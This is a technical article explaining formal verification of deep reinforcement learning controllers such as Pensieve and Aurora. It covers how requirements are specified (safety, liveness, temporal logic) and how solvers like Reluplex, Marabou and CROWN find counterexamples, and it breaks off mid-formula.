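# Formal verification of requirements for deep reinforcement learning controllers using counterexamples

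## Controllers trained by reward, and why testing them is not enough

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score it receives after each decision. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. Researchers have trained such networks to pick the resolution of streamed video, schedule jobs in computing clusters, set the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet, and steer robots and cars. A network that makes such decisions in a running system is called a controller.

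Formal verification uses automated mathematical reasoning to determine whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. When it succeeds, it produces either a proof that the system always meets the requirement or a counterexample, a concrete situation in which it does not. Engineers have long applied it to chips and software. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, presented what was to their knowledge the first framework for formally verifying deep reinforcement learning systems, along with a tool called Verily.

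### Learning from reward

Video streaming is a good running example. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks, typically two to six seconds long, and encodes every chunk at several levels of compression (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, *Learning in situ*, 2019). The player downloads chunks into a buffer, and playback drains the buffer at one second of video per second. If the buffer runs empty, the picture freezes until more video arrives. Before each download, a rule chooses the chunk's bitrate, the amount of data per second of video. A higher bitrate looks better but takes longer to download. Engineers used to write this rule by hand, but Pensieve (Hongzi Mao, Ravi Netravali and Mohammad Alizadeh, 2017) uses a neural network instead.

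The *state* is what the controller observes when it chooses. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) lists the 25 numbers that make up Pensieve's state: the bitrate of the last chunk, the measured throughput for each of the last eight chunks, the download times of the same eight, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left, and six entries for the available versions of the next chunk. The *action* is one of six bitrates between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second. In the usual experimental set-up, which *Karma* (2023) follows, the bitrates correspond to resolutions from 240p to 1440p, and the test video has 48 chunks of about four seconds each.

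The *reward* is the score that follows each action. Pensieve's reward rises with the bitrate and falls with freezes and with jumps in bitrate. Yan and colleagues give a formula of the same shape for a streaming algorithm of their own:

score = Q(now) − λ · |Q(now) − Q(previous)| − μ · max(T − B, 0)

Here Q is the picture quality of a chunk, T the time the chunk takes to arrive and B the seconds of video in the buffer, so the last term measures the length of the freeze. They set λ to 1 and μ to 100, and these constants determine which mistakes the controller learns to avoid most. Average picture quality in their trial was about 17 on the scale they used, so a two-second freeze, which subtracts 200 points, cancels out the picture quality of about a dozen average chunks.

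A choice that scores well now may leave the buffer nearly empty three chunks later. Training therefore aims at the *discounted return*, the expected sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten decisions away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, and the aim of training is to find a policy with the highest possible return.

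A program could store its estimate of each action's worth in each state in a table if there were few enough states. Landers and Doryab (2023) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* that this quickly becomes impractical, since chess has around 10¹²⁰ states and a robot's sensor readings form a continuum. A neural network replaces the table with a formula that also gives an answer for states not encountered in training. Some training methods fit the network's outputs to the *action value*, the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. In others, including Pensieve's, the outputs are probabilities for the possible actions, and the program samples from them during training to explore. In deployment, engineers commonly have the controller always choose the action with the highest output, and the verification work on networked systems mostly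 assumes this deterministic form.

### A small network in a loop

Most of these networks are *feedforward* networks, which consist of layers of units with connections running only from earlier layers to later ones. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The most common activation function here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

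*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) works through a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. When both inputs equal 1, the first hidden unit computes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and passes on 4. The second computes −5 + 1 + 2 = −2 and passes on 0. The next layer turns these values into 0 and 9, and the output is −18. A real controller differs from this only in scale. Training adjusts the weights and constants, and once it stops they are fixed, so the controller is a fixed arithmetic calculation. But nobody can tell from reading the numbers how the controller will behave across all its inputs.

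A controller runs in a loop, so each output affects its next input, whereas an image classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture. For example, a video player might have 8 seconds of video in its buffer and a connection that delivers 2 megabits per second. If the network picks the top bitrate, 4,300 kilobits per second, a four-second chunk is 17.2 megabits and takes 8.6 seconds to arrive. The picture freezes for 0.6 seconds, and the network's next input shows a buffer of 4 seconds, a slow download and a last bitrate of 4,300. If it picks 750 kilobits per second instead, the chunk arrives in 1.5 seconds and the next input shows a buffer of 10.5 seconds.

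The controller partly determines which states it will encounter. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that small errors can therefore accumulate, and a policy that withstands small disturbances at every step may still reach an unsafe state after many steps.

### What testing leaves open

Testing a controller on recorded, simulated or live conditions can expose faults, but Eliyahu and colleagues stress that it cannot prove there are none, even in situations that differ only slightly from those tested. Most of Pensieve's 25 inputs vary continuously, so it has infinitely many possible states, and any test set covers only finitely many.

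The trial by Yan and colleagues shows how large this gap is in practice. They ran a free television-streaming website called Puffer and randomly assigned each session to one of several bitrate algorithms. Of the 458,801 streams in the main analysis, only 15,788, or 3%, froze at all. Because freezes are rare and a few streams account for much of the frozen time, even 1.75 years of video per algorithm left an uncertainty of 10% to 17% either way in the average share of time that viewers spent waiting. A fault confined to one narrow combination of buffer level and download history could persist throughout such a trial without noticeably changing that average. Zangooei and colleagues similarly observe that the violations their verifiers found in CMARS, which allocates wireless capacity, lay in corner cases that standard performance metrics would probably miss.

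Most developers train controllers in simulation, because reinforcement learning needs an environment that reacts to each decision, and mistakes on a live system would affect paying customers. Pensieve learned in a simulator that advances one chunk at a time, a technique that many later systems adopted, according to *An End-to-End Pipeline Perspective on Video Streaming in Best-Effort Networks* (2024). The original Pensieve paper reported that the controller beat older methods in simulation and in tests on real networks. On Puffer, where Yan and colleagues trained Pensieve with the released code and advice from its developers, viewers spent 0.17% of their time waiting, against 0.19% under a simple hand-written rule based mainly on the buffer. The difference was within the noise, and the simple rule delivered better picture quality.

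This comparison slightly disadvantaged Pensieve, because the simple rule used a measure of perceived picture quality and Yan and colleagues could not adapt Pensieve to do the same. On slow connections Pensieve did reduce freezes, but with somewhat lower picture quality. Their own algorithm, Fugu, provides clearer evidence. It plans ahead using a neural network that predicts download times. The version trained on real Puffer traffic did best overall in the trial, but the version trained in a network emulator did worse on real users than every other algorithm, even though the emulator replayed recorded broadband traces. Fugu's neural network learns from labelled data rather than reward. Yan and colleagues suspect that reward-trained controllers are, if anything, at a greater disadvantage, because the whole training environment has to be right, not only the data.

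More generally, Eliyahu and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantees of machine learning assume that training and use draw on the same distribution of cases. A reinforcement learner trains in a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of a controller interacting with its environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. A controller that trains on an artificial network and then runs on the Internet has moved to a different process, so the guarantees no longer apply. Training on live traffic narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since routes change and new sources of traffic appear. The effect on performance varies. When Yan and colleagues compared a predictor trained in February with one that they retrained daily into August, they found no detectable difference in performance.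 But that result, too, is about averages, so it doesn't show whether a controller meets a requirement of the form "never do this".

### A proof or a counterexample

A verifier takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a description of forbidden outputs, and determines whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. It does this by analyzing the network's weights and ReLUs instead of trying inputs one by one. If no input produces a forbidden output, the result is a proof for the whole region, including the infinitely many inputs that no test would have tried. Otherwise, the verifier returns an input that does, called a counterexample. For example, if the output of the toy network above must always be positive, the input (1, 1) is a counterexample because its output is −18.

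Verification guarantees only that a controller meets the stated requirements. Classical software verification often proves that a program computes the correct function, but Landers and Doryab note that this makes no sense for a neural network, which people use precisely because they cannot write that function down. There is also no list of the best bitrate for every state. People can, however, specify behaviour they would insist on in clear cases. Kazak and colleagues, for instance, required that Pensieve choose the lowest bitrate when the buffer holds less than four seconds and all recent chunks were of low resolution and arrived slowly. A controller can meet every such requirement and still perform poorly. Zangooei and colleagues give the extreme example of a network that always outputs the same action, which never overreacts to noise but is useless. Verification therefore supplements reward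 figures and field trials but cannot replace them.

A counterexample is more useful than a bare "no" because an engineer can examine it. Kazak and colleagues proposed using counterexamples to guide changes to the network's architecture and to identify circumstances in which another rule should override the network's decision. Eliyahu and colleagues, who extended Verily into a platform called whiRL, kept the override and added two uses that concern training. A counterexample may indicate that the controller has not trained for long enough or on enough data. In some cases, developers can also add the counterexample itself to the training data, which is called *adversarial training*. In 2021 these uses were still suggestions. The whiRL paper's experiments only found counterexamples, and it left to future work how far they could improve training.

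### Why networked systems came first

Verification is expensive. The general problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of units, and a sequence of decisions makes things worse because the verifier must handle one copy of the network for each step. Eliyahu and colleagues put the limit of the tools of 2021 at tens of thousands of neurons at most. They also noticed that the controllers which networking researchers were building fell far below it:

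| System | Task | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | allocating computing resources to jobs | 20 |
| Aurora | Internet congestion control | 48 |
| Decima | scheduling jobs in a data-processing cluster | 48 |
| Pensieve | choosing video bitrates | 384 |
| NeuroCuts | classifying network packets | 1,024 |
| AuTO | optimising data-centre traffic | 1,200 |
| NEO | optimising database queries | about 1,500 |

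Their explanation is that human experts have already selected the relevant inputs. A vision network has to extract the relevant information from raw pixels, whereas Pensieve and Aurora receive a short list of quantities, such as throughput, delay and buffer level, and a small network is enough to turn these into a decision. The set of actions also tends to be small, with six for Pensieve and at most about thirty for CMARS.

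Zangooei and colleagues still relied on the same circumstance in 2026, and they also measured how network size affects verification. They trained two versions of Pensieve, with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters. The two earned nearly identical rewards during training, but on a requirement about responding to higher throughput, the smaller version left about 45% fewer queries undecided at the ten-minute time limit. For this task, at least, a developer could choose the network that was easier to verify and lose almost no reward.

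Hand-picked inputs also make the loop easier to model, since much of the next state follows directly from the current one. For example, the record of past downloads shifts along by one place and gains one new entry. Each input also means something to an engineer, who can write "the buffer holds less than four seconds" as a bound on one number. The engineer has no comparable way to write "a pedestrian is about to cross" as bounds on the pixels of a camera image.

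## Turning an expectation into a requirement that can be checked

An engineer might expect a video player not to stay at low quality on a fast connection. A verifier cannot check this expectation as written, because it doesn't specify how fast the connection must be, how long the player may stay at low quality, or what state it starts from. Someone has to express these details as formulas over the controller's inputs and outputs. Eliyahu and colleagues do this by defining a state space, a set of initial states, a transition relation, and a condition that identifies bad or good states. These concepts come from *model checking*, the branch of formal verification that examines how a system can move from state to state.

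### States, starting points and transitions

The *state space* S is the set of all inputs the network could receive. If each input has a lower and an upper bound, S is a box with one dimension per input, and it usually contains infinitely many states. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) also count the network's output as part of the state, so that a condition on states can include what the controller does in them.

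The formula I(x) is true of the *initial states*, where a run may begin, and it depends on the requirement. For Aurora, the Internet congestion controller, Eliyahu and colleagues let every state be initial because such a controller has to cope whenever a route changes or other traffic appears. Pensieve's runs begin only in states where the player has downloaded one chunk at the default bitrate, which is the second lowest, and all older entries in its history are zero.

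The *transition relation* T(x, x′) is true if the system can go from state x to state x′ in one step. The controller always reacts to a given state in the same way, but the environment does not, so most states have many possible successors. For Pensieve, T consists of four conditions:

- the download history in x′ is the history in x, shifted by one place;
- the number of chunks left has dropped by one;
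- the last bitrate in x′ is the one the network chose in x;
- the size of the last chunk matches that choice.

None of these conditions relates the new buffer level to the old one, so the formula also allows jumps in the buffer that no player could produce. Such a model, called an *over-approximation*, allows everything the real system can do and possibly more, so a proof in the model also holds for the real system. But a counterexample may be *spurious*, meaning that it relies on a step that cannot occur in practice.

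Most existing verifiers also restrict these formulas to linear or piecewise-linear constraints, joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies". In Pensieve, chunk size is the product of two inputs, throughput and download time. This relationship is not linear, so Eliyahu and colleagues held one of the inputs constant in their queries. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the limited range of expressible properties among the current challenges in verifying neural networks.

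### Safety, liveness and bounded liveness

A *safety requirement* demands that the system never reach a bad state. The engineer writes a formula B(x) that is true of the bad states. A violating run is then a finite sequence of states x₁, …, xₙ with

I(x₁), T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) for every i < n, and B(xᵢ) for some i.

A *liveness requirement* demands that the system eventually reach a good state, one for which a formula G(x) is true. A long wait alone cannot refute this, since a good state might come next. A loop can. With ¬ for "not", a violating run has the form

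I(x₁), T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) for every i < n, ¬G(xᵢ) for every i, and xₙ = xⱼ for some j < n.

The last state repeats an earlier one, so the system can repeat this loop forever without reaching a good state. A system with infinitely many states could also avoid the good ones forever without repeating a state. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not cover such runs.

*Bounded liveness* replaces the loop with a deadline. A violating run has k states, for a chosen k, and satisfies

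I(x₁), T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) for every i < k, and ¬G(xᵢ) for every i from l to k.

The number l lets the engineer allow a grace period at the start.

### One decision, a whole run, or two inputs compared

Marzari and colleagues draw a related distinction between stepwise and multi-step verification. A stepwise requirement concerns a single decision: no input that satisfies a condition P may produce an output that satisfies a condition Q, which usually describes the unwanted behaviour. In their example, a robot with an obstacle directly ahead must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading close to the true one. The multi-step counterpart is that no run from a given set of starting positions may end in a collision. A robot that always turns away from obstacles directly ahead meets the first requirement but could still hit a wall while turning.

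*Robustness* means that small changes in the input cause at most small changes in the output. Zangooei, Arashloo and Boutaba (2023), in *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, define it for controllers whose actions are numbers, such as bitrates:

|N(x + ε) − N(x)| ≤ d for every input x and every ε whose entries are all at most l in size.

N(x) is the action chosen in state x, and here l is the largest allowed disturbance of any input. The verifier has to compare two copies of the network, one with the original input and one with the disturbed input. Another property is *monotonicity*, which means that raising one input never moves the action in the wrong direction. For example, Pensieve should not choose a lower bitrate when throughput rises and everything else stays the same.

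Marzari and colleagues point out that safety and robustness can be the same requirement for a single decision. This happens when P covers only a small neighbourhood of one state and Q covers every action except the right one. In general they differ, because robustness concerns only whether the action changes, not whether it is right.

### Aurora and the excellent network

Aurora observes three statistics for each of its last ten choices of sending rate, so its network has 30 inputs. The latency ratio is the current delay divided by the lowest delay so far. The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive, so 1 means no loss and 2 means half the packets were lost. The latency gradient shows whether the delay is rising or falling. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

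The expectation is that Aurora should not keep holding or lowering its rate when the network is excellent. Eliyahu and colleagues encode this as a liveness requirement in which a state is *not* good if all of the following hold:

- all ten latency gradients lie in [−0.01, 0.01];
- all ten latency ratios lie in [1.00, 1.01];
- all ten sending ratios equal 1;
- the output is zero or negative.

If the lowest delay so far is 50 milliseconds, the second condition allows at most 50.5. Every other state counts as good, including those with less than excellent network conditions, so the requirement applies only while the network remains excellent. A violating run is a loop in which all four conditions hold in every state, and whiRL found one. The sending rate is not among the 30 inputs, so a state can recur even while the rate keeps falling.

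The same condition on states can produce very different requirements depending on whether it is used for safety or liveness. Eliyahu and colleagues describe a connection with steady, low delay and heavy loss, where every sending ratio is at least 2 and the output is zero or positive, meaning the controller holds or raises its rate. If such a state is classed as bad, the safety requirement is that the controller must lower the rate immediately. If it is classed only as not good, the liveness requirement is that the controller must eventually lower the rate. The safety requirement concerns a single decision because every state of Aurora is initial, so any bad state is a violating run of length one.

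### Pensieve and the chunk counter

Pensieve should not stream a whole short video at the lowest bitrate over an excellent connection. The liveness check cannot detect a violation of this requirement, although it looks like another liveness requirement because a single low choice does little harm. The check depends on a state recurring (xₙ = xⱼ), which is impossible here because one of Pensieve's inputs is the number of chunks left, and that number falls by one at every step. A controller that always picked the lowest bitrate would therefore pass.

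Eliyahu and colleagues therefore use bounded liveness. A state is not good if the buffer holds at least four seconds of video, past chunks each took less than four seconds to download, and the network picks the lowest bitrate. A violating run of k states corresponds to a video of 4(k + 1) seconds in which every chunk after the first arrives at the lowest bitrate. They checked every k from 2 to 8 and found violations at each. The longest of these videos lasts 36 seconds, while the usual 48-chunk test video lasts more than three minutes. A violation with k = 2 involves only two poor choices in a 12-second clip, which few viewers would mind.

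A second requirement covers very poor connections. Under this requirement, a state is not good if the buffer holds a single chunk, each past download took longer than four seconds, and the network picks any bitrate above the lowest.

### Temporal logic

The word "eventually" can also be ambiguous. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) removes this ambiguity by adding operators for time to ordinary logic. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain that □ means "now and always afterwards" and ◇ means "now or at some later time". Other operators express "next" and "until". A safety requirement is written □¬B. The formula ◇G requires at least one good state, while □◇G requires good states to keep coming back. The paper's example is a robot in an office building that must visit two offices again and again, never enter the conference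 room while it is busy, and go to the break room at least once.

Consider the sentence "when the network is excellent, Aurora should eventually raise its rate". Let E stand for excellent conditions and R for raising the rate. The sentence could mean either of two formulas:

□(E ⇒ ◇R)

□◇(E ⇒ R)

The first requires Aurora to raise its rate at some point after any moment of excellent conditions, even if the network has since become congested. Aurora violates the second only if, from some point on, conditions stay excellent and it never raises its rate. The loop encoding expresses the second, which is surely what a network engineer wants.

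*Signal temporal logic* (STL) extends LTL to real-valued measurements and time intervals. An engineer can use it to require, for example, that a quantity exceed a threshold within 30 seconds. STL also assigns each run a number that measures how far the run is from violating the formula. STL makes the requirement precise, but the engineer still has to choose the threshold and the time limit, and these remain as arbitrary as before. Richer formulas also take more computation to check. Marzari and colleagues note that the usual method combines the system with an automaton built from the formula, and the result can be exponentially larger than the system itself.

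### Where the constants come from

Eliyahu and colleagues call their choice of constants "fairly ad hoc", and that choice weakens both kinds of result. A proof that covers latency ratios up to 1.01 does not cover 1.02. The condition that every sending ratio equal exactly 1 is even stricter. If Aurora failed to speed up on a connection that steadily lost one packet in a thousand, it would still satisfy the requirement, because the losses would make every state count as good.

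A counterexample may show behaviour that no engineer would want to change. Suppose Pensieve has been downloading four-second chunks at 300 kilobits per second, and each takes 3.9 seconds. The formula classes these downloads as fast, but the connection delivers only about 308 kilobits per second, so a chunk at the next bitrate, 750 kilobits per second, would take nearly ten seconds. With four seconds of video in the buffer, the lowest bitrate is the right choice, but the formula still classes the state as not good. An engineer therefore has to check the numbers in a counterexample before treating it as a fault.

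One remedy is to vary the constants and see where the answer changes. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) automates this with a tool called Reinfier. The user writes a requirement with open parameters, and the tool searches for *breakpoints*, the values at which the verdict changes from proven to violated. In the paper's example, a network's output should be above 0 for every positive input. The search shows that the output is guaranteed only to be above −5 early in training, and above −2 later. These figures measure progress, whereas checking the original requirement would have given "no" both times. With several open parameters, the search steps through values of all but one and runs a binary search on the last, so the number of checks multiplies.

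Amir and colleagues apply the same idea to Aurora's heavy-loss requirement by searching for the lowest bound on the sending ratio above which Aurora always lowers its rate, instead of fixing that bound at 2. The user sets a maximum M, and the verifier first checks the range from the midpoint between 2 and M up to M. If it finds a violation, the search moves the bound up, and otherwise it moves the bound down. Binary search works here because narrowing the range can never create a new violation. The resulting bound is based on the controller's behavior rather than an engineer's guess, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

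Other methods map the whole region of inputs in which a controller violates a requirement. Marzari and colleagues report that on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region, while an approximate method called PREMAP recovered about 91% of it in 13 seconds.

Requirements that compare two inputs avoid part of the problem. In their 2023 paper, Zangooei and colleagues object that whiRL's requirements cover only a restricted part of the input space, whereas monotonicity applies everywhere and needs no definition of an excellent network. Robustness still needs a disturbance l and a tolerance d, but the exact values matter little when the violation is large. In CMARS, the group's controller for wireless capacity, a change of 0.0001 in inputs scaled from 0 to 1 shifted the allocation by 16 units out of 30, which is more than any plausible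 tolerance. But comparisons cannot replace the other requirements, because a controller can respond in the right direction to every change and still send far too slowly.

### What the list leaves out

A list of requirements can omit an important one even when its constants are well chosen. Manganaris and colleagues observe that complete and correct specifications become harder to write as the system becomes harder to model, and robots in continuous, uncertain and only partly observable surroundings are very hard to model. One response is *specification mining*, in which a program infers formulas from recorded behaviour or informal descriptions. Manganaris and colleagues report that searching all of STL for such formulas remains intractable, and that no finite recording can directly show whether a system meets a requirement about an infinite run. A more basic problem is that formulas inferred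 from a controller's own behaviour may simply describe its faults.

Structured elicitation relies on people instead. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) say that knowing what to specify is one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods. They use FRET, a NASA tool in which engineers write requirements in restricted English, with separate fields for the condition, component, timing and response. The tool translates each sentence into temporal logic. An industrial partner supplied 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller. Discussions with experts and a study of 20 test cases turned these into 42.

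Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, started from an analysis of what could go wrong when a robot helps a person dress. The analysis used a fixed set of guide words for the robot's faults: omission, commission, early, late and value. This makes it less likely that the list includes only failures someone happened to think of. The team rewrote all 146 resulting requirements in FRET's notation and ended with 117 distinct ones, because some split into parts and others required the same behaviour.

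Rewriting the requirements also meant choosing numbers. "Timely" became "within 5 ticks" of the system clock in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in another, and "high accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. An expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory supplied these figures. They are judgements, but a later reader can see who made them and on what basis. Neither project used a controller trained by reward, so they provide evidence about writing requirements but not about applying them to neural networks.

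A second reader can also catch a formula that does not express what its writer meant. The worked example in Eliyahu and colleagues' paper joins three copies of the toy network, one for each step. The inputs are x₁ and x₂ for the first step and x₃ and x₄ for the second, so the successor of x₁ is x₃, but the printed formula for the transitions links x₁ to x₂. A verifier given that formula would return a correct result for a different problem from the one intended. In the dressing project, an expert on the robot and an expert on the notation both checked every formula.

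Standard categories can serve as a checklist too. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) lists 11 requirements for a program that controls the hot rolling of steel, grouped under safety, monotonicity, responsiveness and consistency. Responsiveness requires each output to change for some inputs. This rules out a network that always gives the same output, which would satisfy robustness and monotonicity requirements. The project used an automated prover to establish the three safety requirements and testing to check the responsiveness requirements. Testing can be enough for responsiveness because two inputs that lead to different outputs prove that the controller responds.

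## Finding a counterexample in one decision and in a sequence of decisions

A solver checks a requirement about one decision by searching for an input that satisfies P and makes the network's output satisfy Q, the forbidden behaviour. This problem is called a *verification query*. The solver returns SAT, short for "satisfiable", with a counterexample if such an input exists, and UNSAT if none does, which means that the requirement holds. The toy network from the previous sections is small enough to check by hand, using the same steps that solvers carry out on real controllers.

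### One decision, case by case

Call the two inputs x and y, and let both lie between −1 and 1. The network computes

a = ReLU(x + 2y + 1)

b = ReLU(−5x + y + 2)

c = ReLU(−2a + b + 1)

d = ReLU(3a + b − 3)

output = c − 2d

Without the ReLUs, these would be linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, would answer the query quickly. Each ReLU has two linear pieces. It is *active* if the sum inside it is zero or more and *inactive*, with an output of zero, if the sum is zero or less. Once the solver assumes one of these cases for every ReLU, only linear constraints remain. Four ReLUs have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of cases.

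Three cases are enough to find the highest possible output:

- If c is inactive, the output is −2d, which is never above 0.
- If c is active and d is inactive, the output is −2a + b + 1. Because d is inactive, 3a + b is at most 3, so b is at most 3 − 3a and the output is at most 4 − 5a.
- If both are active, the output is 7 − 8a − b. Now 3a + b is at least 3, so b is at least 3 − 3a, and the output is again at most 4 − 5a.

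Since a is never negative, the output never exceeds 4. This proves the requirement "the output is always below 10". The proof took three cases instead of sixteen because whether a and b were active made no difference.

The requirement "the output is always below 3" fails if some input produces an output of 4, which requires a = 0 and b = 3. For b = 3, y must equal 5x + 1. Substituting this into x + 2y + 1 ≤ 0, the condition for a = 0, gives x ≤ −3/11. At the point (−3/11, −4/11), a = 0, b = 3, c = 4 and d = 0, so the output is 4 and the point is a counterexample. The same maximum occurs along the whole line segment from this point to (−2/5, −1), but a solver needs to return only one input.

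### Discarding cases with bounds

A solver can often discard cases by calculating how large or small each quantity could be. With x and y between −1 and 1, the sum inside a lies between −2 and 4, and the sum inside b lies between −4 and 8. So a is at most 4 and b at most 8. The same arithmetic puts the sum inside c between −7 and 9, the sum inside d between −3 and 17, and the output between −34 and 9. These ranges prove "always below 10" without considering any cases.

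The ranges don't prove "always below 5", although that is also true. The upper limit of 9 comes from combining a = 0, b = 8 and d = 0, but d is 5 when b = 8. Calculating each range separately ignores such connections between variables.

Bounds become more useful after the solver has fixed a few cases. If it assumes that a and b are both inactive, the sum inside c is 1 and the sum inside d is −3, so c must be active and d inactive. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found that in their networks of 300 ReLUs, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs into cases was often enough for the bounds to settle all the others.

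A smaller input region also gives narrower ranges, so fewer ReLUs are unsettled. In one robustness check, proving that the network's advice stays the same took 6 seconds for disturbances of up to 0.01 and about four hours for disturbances of up to 0.1.

### Why the worst case stays hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. One part of the proof is easy, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. The other part shows that a network can encode 3-SAT, a notoriously hard logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether n conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three statements is true", can all hold together.

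To build the network, let an input of 1 stand for a true statement and 0 for a false one. For three statements q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. A negated statement enters as 1 − q. The network adds up the results for all n conditions, so its output can equal n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody knows of an algorithm that is.

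The construction must also stop inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. The paper's expression for this doesn't work, since it also accepts 1/2. Requiring q − ReLU(2q − 1) = 0 instead easily fixes the proof of the theorem, since only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result. The time a particular query takes depends on how many cases the solver can discard, and the main algorithms differ in how many they discard.

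### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex extends the simplex method to ReLUs. It is a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, a tool that combines a logical search through cases with a specialised procedure, here one for arithmetic. Reluplex stores the input and output of each ReLU as separate values and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU constraint. It then corrects one violated constraint at a time.

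Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The query is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Every value starts at zero.

1. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two ReLU results, so the solver raises the first result to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU now has 0 before it and 0.5 after it, so the solver raises the value before it to 0.5.
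4. That value must equal the input x, so x becomes 0.5. The value before the second ReLU becomes −0.5, which correctly gives 0.

All constraints now hold, and the answer is SAT with x = 0.5. The solver never had to split a ReLU into cases. On larger networks, it splits a ReLU only after correcting it five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. If a case leads to a contradiction, the solver also identifies which assumption caused it. After eight nested assumptions, for example, it may find that the fifth caused the contradiction and discard the last three without exploring their alternatives.

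The 45 test networks, each with five inputs, were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes that listed the advice for each situation. Given eight simple queries and a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all of them. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, answered three, and four general-purpose SMT solvers answered at most two each.

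Harder queries took much longer. One requirement was that, when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advice or report no conflict. Reluplex found a counterexample after about 11 hours and 116,697 case splits. The counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex proved another requirement, about distant and slower aircraft, for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

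Reluplex is also the basis of *Marabou*, the solver that both Verily and whiRL use for their queries. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, a type often used for images. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report in *Marabou 2.0* that a procedure called DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex as Marabou's default. DeepSoI adds up how badly the current values violate all the ReLUs and tries to reduce this total, whereas Reluplex corrects one ReLU at a time. A total of zero gives a counterexample. If the search gets stuck, the solver splits the ReLU that has the greatest effect on the total. It also recalculates the bounds each time it reaches a new combination of cases.

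A SAT answer is easy to check, but an UNSAT answer normally requires trust in the solver. This is a concern with Reluplex because it uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer. Marabou 2.0 can produce a certificate for an UNSAT answer, which a separate program then checks. The certificate lists the cases the solver considered and, for each one, a combination of the constraints that no values within the bounds can satisfy. In the 2024 version, certificates did not yet work with some of the solver's features, including parallel solving.

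### Bound propagation and alpha-beta-CROWN

Other verifiers start by calculating a range that is certain to contain every possible output, instead of searching for a violating input. The requirement holds if the range contains no forbidden outputs and fails if it contains only forbidden outputs. If the range contains both allowed and forbidden outputs, the result is undecided, and the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones and calculates new bounds for each. This strategy is called *branch and bound*.

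The simple ranges calculated for the toy network are one way to obtain bounds. CROWN, a more precise method, encloses each unsettled ReLU between two straight lines. If the sum z inside a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the ReLU's output is

- at most u(z − l)/(u − l);
- at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1.

CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with one of its bounding lines, until it has bounded the output by a single linear function of the network's inputs. It is fast, but it cannot use the assumptions that branch and bound introduces. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added a way to use them, and its method is part of the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN.

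The toy network shows what the addition contributes. This table compares upper bounds that use only the ranges of a and b with upper bounds that also use the assumption about d:

| Case | Output | Ranges only | With the assumption about d |
|---|---|---|---|
| c inactive | −2d | 0 | 0 |
| c active, d inactive | −2a + b + 1 | 9 | 4 |
| c active, d active | 7 − 8a − b | 7 | 4 |

In the last case, the assumption is that 3a + b − 3 is zero or more. Adding a non-negative multiple β of this quantity can only raise the expression for the output, so

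7 − 8a − b + β(3a + b − 3)

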